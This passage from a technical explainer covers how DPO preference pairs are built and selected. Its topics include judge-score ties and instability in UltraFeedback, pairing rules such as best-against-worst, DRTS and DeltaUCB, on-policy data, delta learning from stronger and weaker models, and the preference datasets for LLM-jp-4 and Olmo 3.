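UltraFeedback's scores are whole numbers, and an average of four whole numbers from 1 to 5 can take only 17 values, each 0.25 apart. Good completions therefore share the few highest values. The invented scores below, for two of the egg answers, show how a small change in scores can change a label. Each group of four lists the scores for instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, in that order.

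| Run | Scores for A | Average | Scores for B | Average | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5, 5, 4, 5 | 4.75 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | A chosen |
| 2 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | Tie |
| 3 | 5, 5, 4, 4 | 4.50 | 5, 5, 5, 4 | 4.75 | B chosen |

One of the eight scores changes by a point between the first and second runs, and the preference disappears. One more change reverses it. A score gap of 0.25 is therefore weak evidence that one completion is better.

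Ties are common. UltraFeedback's instructions could yield about 383,800 pairs, but Cui and colleagues trained on 340,025, or 11% fewer, and tied scores are the most likely reason. Some developers break ties with a rule. *Aligning Large Language Models by On-Policy Self-Judgment* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2024) marked the longer completion as better when two average scores were equal, which biases the labels towards longer completions.

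Melikidze and colleagues tried to get finer scores from the judge itself. They rescored UltraFeedback on the same four qualities with Qwen 3 235B, an open model. With whole-number scores, 14.7% of pairs tied. Averaging the numbers from 1 to 5, weighted by the probability the judge assigned to each, removed every tie. For example, a judge that gives 60% to "5" and 40% to "4" produces a score of 4.6 instead of 5.

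But the new scores agreed with the dataset's existing preferences only slightly more often, on 76.7% of pairs instead of 75.4%, so most of the former ties became disagreements. This suggests that many of the tied pairs had no clear winner. It doesn't prove that the finer scores were wrong, because the existing labels are far from certain.

### Asking the judge again

If small gaps reflect real differences, they should appear again in a second run. Yagubyan tested this by giving two small OpenAI models the same 29 comparisons 50 times each. The answers were deliberately close, averaging 9.3 and 9.4 out of 10 when the judges scored them separately. On average, 13.6% of verdicts went against the judge's own majority. Verdicts on most questions were stable, but on about a quarter of questions, more than 20% went against the majority. The 13.6% includes position bias as well as other variation,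 because the order of the answers was random.

Other comparisons show similar instability. Arena-Hard is a benchmark in which an AI judge compares models' answers. *Behind Aggregate Scores* (2026) reports that repeating it for two closely matched models changed the outcome on 21.2% of prompts. The overall result moved by only 0.5 to 1.2 points because most changes cancelled out. A judge that is reliable enough to rank models can therefore be too unstable to trust on a single pair, which is a problem for preference datasets because they consist of single pairs.

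Part of this variation comes from temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses each token. Setting it to zero should make the output nearly identical each time, but verdicts still change. *Jagged Judges* (2026), a study from Meta, tested nine models on difficult judgments, such as whether a reply was safe. Across ten identical repeats, Claude 4.6 Opus changed 1.1% of its verdicts and Grok-4.1 Reasoning changed 11.7%. Swapping the order of two opposing arguments changed 1.9% to 6.4% of verdicts, depending on the model.

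These figures don't apply directly to preference pairs. The Meta team chose borderline cases, which makes judges look less stable than they would be on ordinary ones. On five-point scales, however, it generally counted a change only when the score moved by at least two points. In UltraFeedback, a one-point change on one quality can create or remove a preference.

Repeating a judgment reduces the effect of random variation. In Yagubyan's study, a majority of 11 runs matched the majority of all 50 at least 95% of the time on average. But repetition only shows which answer that judge usually picks. The study's two judges reached the same majority verdict on 76% of comparisons, and repetition would not remove any bias they shared.

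Devine tested whether consistent judgments make better training data. He had GPT-4 rank the same seven answers to each of 2,714 prompts five times, shuffling the answers each time. Only 8.4% of top-ranked answers came top in all five runs, and 20.2% of bottom-ranked answers came bottom in all five. An answer that comes top in 61% of runs has only an 8.4% chance of doing so five times in a row, so the rankings were more consistent than these figures suggest. Still, Nectar relied on a single such ranking per prompt.

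Devine then trained 8-billion-parameter models on the best and worst answers to each prompt. The model trained on only the half of the prompts whose answers GPT-4 had ranked most consistently matched or beat the one trained on all of them in five of six languages on MT-Bench. Its labels were probably more accurate. GPT-4 also ranks answers more consistently when they differ clearly in quality, so the filter probably selected pairs with larger quality gaps, which may also have helped.

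## Turning ranked completions into chosen and rejected pairs

DPO trains on pairs of one chosen and one rejected completion, so a developer with four scored completions has to decide which ones to pair. This decision determines how good the chosen completions are and how wide the score gaps are. Researchers have tested several pairing rules, and their results differ on how much a wide gap helps.

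### Four rules for one prompt

In the egg example, the judge gave answer A 9 points, B 7, C 4 and D 2. The table shows the pairs that four common rules would produce, with the chosen answer first.

| Rule | Pairs | Score gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Best against random | A over B, C or D, with equal chance | 2, 5 or 7 |
| Best against worst | A over D | 7 |
| All pairs | A over B, A over C, A over D, B over C, B over D, C over D | 2, 5, 7, 3, 5, 2 |
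| Best against worst, minimum gap of 3 | A over D | 7 |

Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models and datasets, used best against random for its Zephyr chat model in 2023. With this method, A could be paired with D, which would teach the model to answer the question, with C, which would teach it to get the time right, or with B, which would teach it to add a useful detail. Best against worst would always pair A with D, and a model that has already had SFT probably wouldn't answer a question about cooking times with a remark about protein.

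Using all pairs includes C over D, where the chosen answer is false. This does less harm than it may seem to. At the start of DPO every pair has equal weight, so across the six pairs C is pushed up once and down twice, for a net push down, while A is pushed up three times.

A minimum gap doesn't affect the egg prompt, but it would affect a prompt whose answers scored 9, 9, 8 and 8. Pairing the best answer with the worst would give a gap of only 1, and the judge might well prefer the other answer on a second run. With a minimum gap of 3, the developer would drop the prompt.

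These choices matter because ordinary DPO does not distinguish a clear preference from a slight one, which *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lists as a key limitation. Some variants weight each pair by the difference in reward, or train on the clearest pairs first. A developer who uses ordinary DPO can account for the strength of a preference only by choosing which pairs to include.

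### Faults in the UltraFeedback pairs

Rules that pick the highest and lowest scores also tend to pick scoring errors. In late 2023 Argilla, a company that makes data-labelling tools, found that some completions in UltraFeedback had an overall score of 10 even though GPT-4's critiques described them as poor. Many of these should have scored 1.

Suppose the judge gave D a 1 and the dataset recorded a 10. D would then rank above A. With best against random, D would always be the chosen completion. Best against worst would produce D over C with a gap of 6, and three of the six possible pairs would have their chosen and rejected completions reversed. Requiring a minimum gap would not catch the mistake, because the mistake creates a wide gap.

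Argilla rebuilt the pairs using the average of GPT-4's four quality scores instead of its overall score, and the UltraFeedback team later corrected the overall scores. On a prompt where an overall score was wrong, the correction can change which completion is chosen.

UltraFeedback's other well-known fault is that it includes TruthfulQA questions, which can inflate a model's score on that benchmark. The Allen Institute for AI and Argilla both released versions that remove these prompts and leave the other pairs unchanged. Melikidze and colleagues used the Allen Institute's version to test pairing rules, so the TruthfulQA gains they report should not come from training on the benchmark's questions.

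### On-policy completions

A fixed set of models generated the completions in UltraFeedback in 2023. If a developer trains a different model on them, the training pairs contain text that this model might never produce. The alternative is on-policy data, meaning completions sampled from the model being trained or a recent version of it.

For Tülu 3 in 2024, the Allen Institute collected completions from both a pool of other models and Tülu 3's own SFT model. GPT-4o scored them on the same four qualities as in UltraFeedback. The completion with the highest average score became the chosen one, and the pipeline picked the rejected one at random from those with lower averages. The resulting mixture for the 8-billion-parameter model covers about 272,000 prompts.

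In *Is On-Policy Data Always the Best Choice*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether a model's own completions make better training data than UltraFeedback's. They trained three models for two rounds each, using one source or the other in each round. The prompts were the same throughout, and PairRM, a small preference model, labelled all the pairs. The table gives each model's win rate on AlpacaEval 2, corrected for the AI judge's preference for long answers.

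| First round | Second round | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Zephyr's SFT model | Phi-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 24.6% | 8.1% | 5.8% |
| UltraFeedback | None | 27.7% | 20.8% | 6.0% |
| Own | None | 34.0% | 13.7% | 4.2% |
| UltraFeedback | UltraFeedback | 27.8% | 23.8% | 6.4% |
| UltraFeedback | Own | 40.6% | 33.3% | 4.9% |
| Own | UltraFeedback | 36.4% | 22.2% | 5.7% |
| Own | Own | 44.5% | 19.2% | 5.6% |

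Llama 3, which Meta had already trained on preferences, gained three times as much from its own completions as from UltraFeedback's in the first round. Zephyr's SFT model gained less than half as much from its own completions as from UltraFeedback's, but after a round on UltraFeedback, its own became a much better source. Phi-2, the smallest and weakest of the three, got worse when it started with its own completions.

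Sun and colleagues explain this with two stages. A weak model rarely writes a good answer, so it learns little from its own samples and benefits more from varied text by other models. Once it can write good answers, the quality of the completions matters more than their variety. To check this, the team trained Zephyr's SFT model on completions from Llama 3, which were better than UltraFeedback's but less varied. In the first round, Llama 3's completions added 5.4 points, compared with 12.7 for UltraFeedback. After a first round on UltraFeedback, a second round added 8.6 points with Llama 3's completions but only 3.0 with UltraFeedback.

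The team also proposes a low-compute test for choosing between the sources. A preference model compares the model's own completions with those in the existing dataset, and the developer trains on whichever win more often. At the start, Llama 3's completions won 62% of these comparisons, those from Zephyr's SFT model won 40%, and Phi-2's won 23%, which matches the first-round results. The test failed once, after Zephyr's SFT model had trained on its own completions. Its completions then won 58% of comparisons, yet training on UltraFeedback still improved the model more. The evidence also comes from a single benchmark with an AI judge, so it can't show whether the same order of training would help with mathematics or factual accuracy.

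### Pairing rules on the same prompts

Melikidze and colleagues compared a broad range of pairing rules in March 2026, as part of their work on a system called ActiveUltraFeedback. They collected answers to UltraFeedback's prompts from 30 open models with 0.5 billion to 671 billion parameters, and had Qwen 3 235B score every answer from 1 to 5. They then built a dataset with each rule and ran DPO on each dataset separately, starting from the same Tülu 3 SFT model.

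Scoring 30 completions for every prompt takes a lot of compute, so the team also designed two rules that send only two completions to the judge. Both start from a reward model that predicts a score and an uncertainty range for each completion. Double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS) draws a plausible score for each completion from its range and takes the completion with the highest draw. It then draws again and takes the one with the lowest. DeltaUCB takes the two completions whose scores could differ most within their ranges. For comparison, the team tested ordinary double Thompson sampling, an older method that takes the highest-scoring completion from both rounds of draws, so it tends to pair two strong answers.

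The last column below gives the improvement in the average of four benchmarks: GSM8K (school mathematics problems), IFEval, TruthfulQA and AlpacaEval 2. The SFT model's average was 50.6 out of 100.

| Rule | Mean chosen score | Mean rejected score | Mean gap | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two completions at random | 4.52 | 3.56 | 0.96 | 4.6 |
| Best of four against random | 4.75 | 3.81 | 0.94 | 3.6 |
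| Best of 30 against worst of 30 | 4.92 | 1.60 | 3.32 | 11.1 |
| DRTS | 4.75 | 1.97 | 2.78 | 12.7 |
| DeltaUCB | 4.70 | 2.11 | 2.59 | 12.0 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 4.85 | 4.58 | 0.27 | 2.3 |

Double Thompson sampling's chosen completions were excellent, but its rejected ones were nearly as good, and the model improved little. DRTS had slightly worse chosen completions and far worse rejected ones, and it improved the model more than five times as much. Pairing the best of four completions with a random one did no better than pairing two at random. The chosen completions scored higher, but so did the rejected ones, so the gap stayed the same.

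Pairing the best completion with the worst added 28.9 points on AlpacaEval 2 and 15.0 on TruthfulQA, but only 2.2 on GSM8K, and it lowered the IFEval score by 1.6. The ranking of the three wide-gap rules is uncertain. When the team repeated DRTS and DeltaUCB with five random seeds, the average improvements were 11.4 and 10.1, about the same as the single result for best-against-worst pairing.

The main advantage of DRTS and DeltaUCB is that they need fewer judgements. Models trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of their pairs outperformed models trained on 60,000 pairs chosen at random or made by matching the best completion with a random one. All 30 models still have to answer each prompt, but a smaller pool can work if it is varied enough. With DRTS, a pool of the five largest and five smallest models did about as well as all 30, while a pool of the 15 largest did much worse, probably because their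 answers were too similar in quality.

### Chosen quality or a wider gap

A rule that widens the gap between the chosen and rejected completions often improves the chosen one too, so it is hard to tell which change helped. Pan, Cai and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two effects in *What Matters in Data for DPO?*. They gathered several completions for each of 41,633 UltraFeedback prompts, scored them with a reward model and sorted five per prompt from best to worst. Like Melikidze and colleagues, they started from the Tülu 3 SFT model, whose length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 12.7%.

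Choosing the best completion and rejecting the worst raised the win rate to 36.5%. Choosing the best over the second best still gave 33.6%, but choosing the second worst over the worst gave only 25.8%. The quality of the chosen completion seems to matter much more than that of the rejected one, although choosing a worse completion also narrows the gap between them.

The team built six more datasets, each with a different combination of chosen score and gap between the chosen and rejected scores. Only the differences between the reward model's scores matter, not their signs.

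| Mean chosen score | Mean gap | AlpacaEval 2 win rate |
|---|---|---|
| −2.98 | 3.54 | 33.0% |
| −2.98 | 1.92 | 31.6% |
| −3.56 | 4.51 | 29.2% |
| −3.56 | 1.34 | 28.4% |
| −5.15 | 3.45 | 24.3% |
| −6.59 | 1.49 | 21.3% |

Throughout the table, the win rate rises with the score of the chosen completions. Widening the gap between chosen and rejected scores from 1.34 to 4.51, while keeping the chosen completions fixed, raised the win rate by only 0.8 points.

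Pan and colleagues also offer a mathematical explanation. Suppose that a dataset's chosen and rejected completions are independent draws from two distributions. The model that minimises the DPO loss then gives each completion a probability proportional to

starting probability × (frequency among chosen / frequency among rejected)^(1/β)

Here β (beta) controls how far DPO can move the model from its starting point. If a completion is twice as common among the chosen as among the rejected, its weight doubles at β = 1 and grows about a thousandfold at β = 0.1. Replacing one bad rejected completion with another hardly changes the ratio for good ones. In the egg example, if D were gibberish instead of a remark about protein, the ratio for A would stay the same. But if the chosen and rejected completions had the same distribution, every ratio would be 1 and the model would learn nothing. The gap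 therefore has to be wide enough to separate the two groups, but making the rejected completions worse beyond that point should add little.

In the same paper, when the rejected completions come from the model in training, DPO is at first close to SFT on the chosen completions. Early in DPO, every rejected completion gets about the same downward push. The model produces each text in proportion to its current probability, so the pushes land in that proportion too, and on average they cancel out because the probabilities must add up to 1. The experimental results fit this fairly well. On UltraFeedback prompts, SFT on the best completions gave a win rate of 35.8%, and DPO with the model's own completions as the rejected ones gave 37.6%.

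A small amount of on-policy data was useful in an ordinary DPO dataset. Making 10% of the data on-policy raised the win rate from 34.5% to 39.4% when the chosen completions were good, but only from 25.8% to 27.7% when they were poor. Raising the share to 20% brought no further gain. TruthfulQA scores fell by about two points when the chosen completions were good.

### Leaving out difficult pairs

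Another way to select pairs is by which ones a model can learn. Gao, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Principled Data Selection for Alignment*, split a dataset in half, trained a model with DPO on one half and measured its loss on each pair in the other. They did this in both directions for three different splits, then averaged each pair's losses. A pair counts as difficult if models not trained on it tend to favour the rejected completion, or favour the chosen one only slightly. This difficulty depends on the model's reward margin, so a pair with a wide score gap can still be difficult.

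The team then trained only on the easier half of UltraFeedback, starting with the easiest pairs.

| Model and data | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | Arena-Hard | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B, all pairs | 15.1% | 10.4% | 7.3 |
| Mistral 7B, easier half | 27.1% | 17.0% | 7.4 |
| Llama 3 8B, all pairs | 18.2% | 15.9% | 7.7 |
| Llama 3 8B, easier half | 24.9% | 24.1% | 8.0 |

The size of the improvement is uncertain, because the team took the results for ordinary DPO from an earlier paper and tuned the learning rate for its own runs. Leaving out the difficult pairs still helped in separate experiments with four models and two datasets, where both versions used the same learning rate. Shuffling the easy pairs worked about as well as sorting them, so most of the benefit came from removing the difficult ones.

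Gao, Li and colleagues argue that the difficult pairs are mostly beyond the model's ability, not mislabelled. When they reversed the labels of the hardest 40% of pairs in a smaller dataset, performance did not recover. Reversing the UltraFeedback labels that conflicted with a separate reward model raised Mistral's win rate by only 0.3 points. These results are good evidence that most of the labels are not backwards, but they don't rule out pairs whose responses are about equally good, since reversing a nearly random label leaves it nearly random.

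Their experiments with models of different sizes support the argument about ability more directly. A Qwen 2.5 model with 3 billion parameters did best when trained on 64% of the smaller dataset, while one with 14 billion did best on 81%. Larger models could evidently benefit from pairs that hindered smaller ones. Selecting easy pairs also made answers longer, so part of the apparent gain in quality may reflect a preference for longer answers.

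### How wide a gap is useful

Pan and colleagues found little benefit from a wider gap once the chosen completions were fixed, while Melikidze and colleagues found that pairing rules with wide gaps worked best by far. Pan and colleagues cite two earlier studies that favour large gaps and two that favour moderate ones, though one of the studies favouring large gaps found that pairing the best completion with a random one worked about as well as pairing it with the worst.

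Part of the disagreement comes from what counts as a small gap. In Pan and colleagues' data, the smallest average gap was 1.34 on a reward model's scale. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, this corresponds to a 79% chance that a judge would prefer the chosen completion. The pairs from double Thompson sampling differed by only 0.27 points on a five-point scale, and many were probably close to ties. Both studies are consistent with the idea that a model learns very little from near-ties in DPO.

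That doesn't explain why best against random did so poorly for Melikidze and colleagues, since its average gap of 0.94 was not especially small. The number of candidates may be part of the reason, because best against worst took its chosen completion from all 30 answers and best against random from only four. The chosen completions had average scores of 4.92 and 4.75 respectively, and small gaps near the top of a five-point scale can hide real differences in quality. If so, some of the advantage of best against worst came from better chosen completions, as Pan and colleagues would predict.

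Melikidze and colleagues repeated their comparison with IPO and SimPO, two alternatives to DPO that use different losses. DRTS and DeltaUCB stayed among the best rules with both, but when the dataset was large, random pairs, best-against-random pairs and even the near-ties from double Thompson sampling also did remarkably well. The case for wide gaps and against near-ties is therefore strongest for DPO and for small datasets.

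### Selection rules in LLM-jp-4

*LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Japanese and English models from a Japanese project, with 8 billion and 32 billion parameters. The developers set limits on both the chosen score and the gap between the chosen and rejected scores. They used only on-policy data. For each prompt, they sampled four completions from the SFT model and scored them with an open model, gpt-oss-120b. They avoided GPT-4o and other commercial judges because of restrictions on using their output.

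For most prompts, the judge scored helpfulness from 1 to 10, and the developers paired the best completion with the worst. They kept the pair only if it met three conditions:

- The chosen completion scored more than 6.
- The gap was at least 2 points.
- Neither final answer was more than 1.5 times as long as the other.

In the egg example, choosing A and rejecting D would meet all three conditions. A scored 9, the gap is 7, and A has 13 words to D's 9, a ratio of 1.4. Four answers that scored 9, 9, 8 and 8 would fail because the gap is too small. Scores of 6, 5, 3 and 1 would also fail, even with a gap of 5, because the best answer isn't good enough to imitate. For safety prompts, the judge scored completions from 1 to 5, and the chosen completion had to score more than 3, with a gap of at least 1 point.

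Ties were common enough that the developers needed rules for them. When several completions shared the top score, they picked one at random as the chosen completion. When several shared the bottom score, they paired up to two of them, as rejected completions, with the same chosen one. The final datasets contained 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger.

Liu and colleagues compared the finished models only with other developers' models, so the results don't show how much the selection rules contributed. The pair counts may reflect a limit of on-policy sampling. One set of Japanese mathematics problems yielded 2,251 pairs when the smaller model used little reasoning and 478 when it used a lot, and the larger model yielded fewer in both cases. This is probably because a model that usually solves a problem gives four similar answers, leaving no clearly worse one to reject.

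## Pairs made from a stronger and a weaker model, without a judge

The pairing rules described so far need a judge or a reward model to score the completions. A cheaper method takes one completion from a stronger model and one from a weaker model, and marks the stronger model's completion as chosen without checking either. Geng, Ivison and colleagues argue in *The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) that training on these pairs can improve a model that already writes better answers than either of the two.

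"Delta" means the difference in quality between the two completions. The hypothesis is that preference training on some pairs improves the model beyond the level of the chosen completion, even though that completion is no better than what the model already writes and SFT on it therefore does no good or does harm. In the egg example, a model that already writes answers as good as A has nothing to gain from copying B, but it might still learn from seeing B preferred to C that the cooking time should be right.

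Geng and colleagues first noticed the effect in UltraFeedback. They removed the completions by GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and WizardLM-70B, leaving only completions from models rated lower on Chatbot Arena than the two Llama 3 chat models they wanted to train. SFT on the remaining chosen completions lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's average on eight benchmarks from 63.9 to 56.1, while DPO on the remaining pairs raised it from 63.9 to 64.5. The 3-billion-parameter model's average fell from 57.8 to 54.0 with SFT and rose from 57.8 to 59.0 with DPO.

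### Three bold headings against two

Geng and colleagues tested the idea on something they could count, treating the number of bold headings in an answer as the only measure of its quality. They had Llama 3.2 3B write answers with an exact number of bold headings, checked the counts with a program, and collected 16,384 training examples. The training prompts asked for bold headings without giving a number. Before training, the model wrote an average of 5.9 headings on new prompts like these.

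| Training | Headings in chosen answer | Headings in rejected answer | Average headings afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | 5.9 |
| SFT | 9 | | 24.6 |
| SFT | 3 | | 4.4 |
| SFT | 2 | | 2.9 |
| DPO | 3 | 2 | 81.1 |
| DPO | 2 | 3 | 1.1 |
| DPO | 3 | 3 | 6.1 |

Training the model to imitate answers with three headings lowered its average to 4.4 headings per answer. Training it with DPO to prefer answers with three headings over answers with two raised the average to 81.1, although no answer in those pairs had more than three. Reversing the pairs almost eliminated headings, and training on pairs with equal counts had very little effect, so the increase came from the direction of the contrast rather than from DPO itself.

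The same result shows how far training can overshoot. Asked about routes between tourist attractions, the model gave an answer with 5 headings before training and one with 89 afterwards, because it had separately bolded nearly every word. The second answer scored far higher on the chosen measure but was almost unreadable.

The pairs rank three headings above two, but none compares three with thirty, so the model can't learn from them how many headings are too many. Pan and colleagues' formula depends on how common a completion is among the chosen and the rejected, so it doesn't cover answers with eighty headings, which appear in neither group. How the model treats those answers depends on how it generalises.

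This was an artificial test, and the choice of training settings may have made the overshoot worse. The team tried several learning rates and values of beta and kept the settings that did best on held-out prompts, which probably favoured those that produced the most headings. SFT also overshot when its examples had nine headings, but it produced less than three times as many headings as its examples, while DPO produced 27 times as many as its chosen answers.

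In a second experiment, which used ordinary answers, Geng and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B to prefer its own answers to those of Llama 3.2 3B on 50,000 prompts. Its benchmark average rose from 63.9 to 64.3, while SFT on its own answers lowered it to 62.7 and training on the reversed pairs lowered it to 63.2. The gain of 0.4 points is small, but the chosen answers were no better than what the model could already write.

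### Matching the Tülu 3 data

For a larger test, Geng and colleagues replaced the preference data for Tülu 3. The original recipe used strong generators, including models with 70 billion parameters or more, and about $10,000 worth of GPT-4o judgements. Their version kept the prompts and the 8-billion-parameter SFT model, but took every chosen answer from one small model and every rejected answer from the next smaller model in the same family. When Qwen 2.5 3B produced the chosen answers, generating the answers took about 6% of the original compute. After they removed duplicate prompts, each dataset had 264,806 pairs.

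The table gives average scores on 11 benchmarks.

| Preference data | Chosen model's own average | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|
| None (Tülu 3 SFT model) | | 57.2 |
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B over 0.5B | 45.8 | 59.3 |
| Llama 3.2 3B over 1B | 55.5 | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B over 1.5B | 57.5 | 63.4 |
| Tülu 3 preference data | Many generators | 63.0 |

Training on the best pairs worked as well as training on the Tülu 3 data, even though GPT-4o rated their chosen answers lower, at 3.98 out of 5 against 4.44. The 0.4-point difference between the trained models is too small to show that these pairs were better, since both teams picked their best run from several random seeds. The method also worked on OLMo 2 7B, an earlier open model from the Allen Institute, which averaged 55.0 after training on pairs from the same two Qwen models and 54.8 after training on its original preference data.

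Qwen 2.5 3B was stronger than the SFT model on MATH, a set of competition problems, where it scored 63.1 against 31.2. The SFT model's rise to 42.6 on that benchmark is therefore not evidence of learning from a weaker model. The pairs made with Qwen 2.5 1.5B give cleaner evidence. That model scored 66.2 on GSM8K, below the SFT model's 76.0, yet training the SFT model to prefer its answers to those of the 0.5B model raised the SFT model's score to 79.8.

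In one pair, the prompt describes a pupil who brings two and a half dozen cupcakes to a class of 27 students, a teacher and an aide. Three students are away, everyone present gets one cupcake, and the prompt asks how many are left. The 3B model counted 26 people and correctly answered 4, while the 1.5B model left out the two adults and answered 6. In other pairs, the larger model gave more detail or showed its working where the smaller one gave only an answer.

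Model size is an imperfect label, because the smaller model sometimes writes the better answer. When GPT-4o scored the Qwen 3B and 1.5B answers, it preferred the 3B model's answer in 80.5% of pairs. Training on GPT-4o's labels gave an average of 62.9, slightly below the 63.4 from always preferring the larger model's answer. Changing about a fifth of the labels made little difference, which suggests that the consistent difference between the two models mattered more than the accuracy of each label.

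A larger model can also be worse in some respects. On tests of whether a model resists jailbreaks, prompts designed to get around its safety training, the Tülu 3 SFT model scored 90.1. After training on pairs that preferred Qwen 3B's responses to Qwen 1.5B's, it scored 74.7. Geng and colleagues suggest that the score fell because Qwen 3B was itself easier to jailbreak than Qwen 1.5B. That can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 3B was harder to jailbreak than Llama 3.2 1B, and training on that pair still lowered the score to 82.0. The original Tülu 3 data lowered it to 79.1, so the prompts shared by all these datasets may be partly responsible.

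### How much better the stronger model should be

Qwen 2.5 comes in seven sizes, from 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, which gives 21 pairs of a larger and a smaller model. Geng and colleagues used 100,000 prompts to build a dataset from each pair and trained the Tülu 3 SFT model on each dataset. GPT-4o scored 10,000 answers from each of the seven Qwen models on a scale from 1 to 5.

The average score gap predicted the benchmark results well. Models improved as the gap grew to about 0.55 points, after which the gains levelled off. The original Tülu 3 data fit the same trend. Both that data and the Qwen 3B over 1.5B pairs had gaps above 0.55, which helps explain why the models trained on them performed alike.

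The figure of 0.55 is an average over a dataset in which some pairs differ widely and others are tied or in the wrong order, so it would make a poor cut-off for individual pairs. It also depends on how GPT-4o assigns scores. Melikidze and colleagues saw little improvement from best-against-random pairs with an average gap of 0.94, but a different judge had scored those pairs.

Two of the 21 datasets made the model worse than it was before DPO. They paired the 72B model's answers with those of the 32B and 14B models, so both answers were usually much better than the trained model's own. During training, the probabilities of the chosen and rejected answers both fell. Geng and colleagues suspect that this does particular harm when both answers are good, because the model then learns to avoid good behaviour. The reward margin can still widen while both probabilities fall.

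The quality of the chosen answers mattered mainly when it was low. Chosen answers from Qwen 1.5B, which is much weaker than the SFT model, helped less than the gap between them and the rejected answers would predict. Once the chosen answers came from a model about as good as the one being trained, better ones added little. Pan and colleagues, starting from the same SFT model, had found that the quality of the chosen answers mattered most. Both findings could be right if the poorer chosen answers in Pan and colleagues' data were worse than those the SFT model could already produce.

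Later work found more cases in which the method failed. *From "Weak" Signals to Strong Models* (2026) reports that training Qwen3-8B on pairs from a 7B and a 3B search model in the ZeroSearch family lowered its score by 1.3 points on MuSiQue, a benchmark of questions that require several facts. Across seven other same-family pairings, the larger model was right more often by 14 to 16 percentage points on search tasks but only 6 to 8 on reasoning tasks. In most pairs of answers, both were wrong. *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2026) reports that using only two generators can introduce biases throughout a dataset.

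### Why two weak teachers can help

Geng and colleagues also proved that delta learning can work in logistic regression, a much simpler model that sorts inputs into two classes. Each model is an arrow in a many-dimensional space, and its accuracy depends only on the angle between its arrow and the ideal one. A student learns by preferring a stronger teacher's labels to a weaker teacher's.

On average, training moves the student in the direction of the stronger teacher's vector minus the weaker teacher's. Both vectors may point far from the ideal direction, but the stronger teacher's is closer to it, so their difference points partly in the right direction. The rest of the difference comes from the teachers' errors.

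Let s, c and r be the cosines of the angles that the student, the stronger teacher and the weaker teacher make with the ideal arrow. A cosine of 1 means a perfect model, and 0 means one that does no better than guessing. The main condition for improvement is

(c − r) × (1 − s²) > s × overlap

The left side is the useful signal, which grows with the difference between the teachers and shrinks as the student approaches perfection. The overlap measures how closely the errors in the training step align with the student's existing errors. Training helps if the useful signal outweighs the reinforcement of those existing errors.

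Suppose the student is 80% accurate and the teachers are 70% and 60% accurate. Then s is 0.81, c is 0.59 and r is 0.31, so the left side is about 0.10. Two random directions in a high-dimensional space are nearly perpendicular, so the overlap is usually close to zero. Geng and colleagues calculate that with more than 2,000 dimensions, at least 90% of such teacher pairs would improve the student.

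However, the improvement can be very small, and it doesn't last if training continues. If the errors of all three models are exactly perpendicular, the student in this example peaks at about 80.2% accuracy. Training a little more than twice as far in the same direction brings accuracy back below 80%, and with unlimited training it would approach 57%, which is worse than either teacher. Throughout, the student increasingly favours the stronger teacher's labels.

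The simple model is useful for illustrating over-optimisation, but it is a poor guide to how much a chat model will gain. The gradient of its loss with respect to the margin stays constant as the margin widens, while DPO's shrinks. The gains of several points in the Tülu 3 experiments are also much larger than the gain in this example.

### The preference data for Olmo 3

The Allen Institute used delta learning for Olmo 3, a family of open models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes one dataset for Olmo 3 Think, which writes out its reasoning before it answers, and another for Olmo 3 Instruct, which answers directly.

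For Think, Qwen3 32B generated every chosen completion and Qwen3 0.6B every rejected one, both in reasoning mode. The developers dropped the judge partly because few open models showed their reasoning, so they lacked the varied pool of generators that the UltraFeedback method needs. They filtered the chosen completions by topic and for mentions of a model's identity, but not the rejected ones, because errors in those might make the contrast more useful.

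Qwen3 32B averaged 83.2 on ten benchmarks, against 70.3 for a development version of the 7B SFT model. Even so, further SFT on Qwen3 32B's completions lowered the 7B model's average to 64.5, while DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9. Ettinger and colleagues think the 7B model had already learned from better examples during its earlier SFT. DPO raised the score on the 2025 AIME, a mathematics competition, from 58.8 to 66.3, but lowered the IFEval score from 79.7 to 75.2.

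For Instruct, the developers combined three kinds of pairs:

- Qwen3 32B over Qwen3 0.6B, with the reasoning mode off.
- Pairs that GPT-4.1 judged, using a modernised version of the UltraFeedback method.
- 10,000 conversations with several turns, in which the two completions differed only in the last turn. These paired either the same two Qwen models or GPT-4o with GPT-3.5.

Ettinger and colleagues first built the judged pairs with newer generators and a newer judge in place of GPT-4o, but the results were no better than with the preference data from OLMo 2. They suspect that most of the generators had become too good, leaving little difference between the chosen and rejected completions. To increase the contrast, they included completions from weaker models for every prompt and used the lowest-scoring completion as the rejected one.

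The table shows results for a development version of the 7B model. The average covers nine benchmarks, including the three in the other columns. BIG-Bench Hard is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

| Preference data | Average | MATH | BIG-Bench Hard | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (SFT model) | 51.9 | 65.5 | 47.7 | 83.2 |
| OLMo 2 data | 55.5 | 71.3 | 55.6 | 84.5 |
| Judged pairs, first version | 55.4 | 72.2 | 51.2 | 80.8 |
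| Judged pairs, weaker models added | 56.3 | 71.6 | 50.4 | 81.9 |
| Judged pairs, worst completion also rejected | 57.4 | 72.6 | 53.6 | 82.3 |
| Qwen3 32B over 0.6B | 57.6 | 79.1 | 49.5 | 78.6 |
| Qwen pairs and judged pairs | 60.4 | 80.0 | 66.9 | 83.0 |

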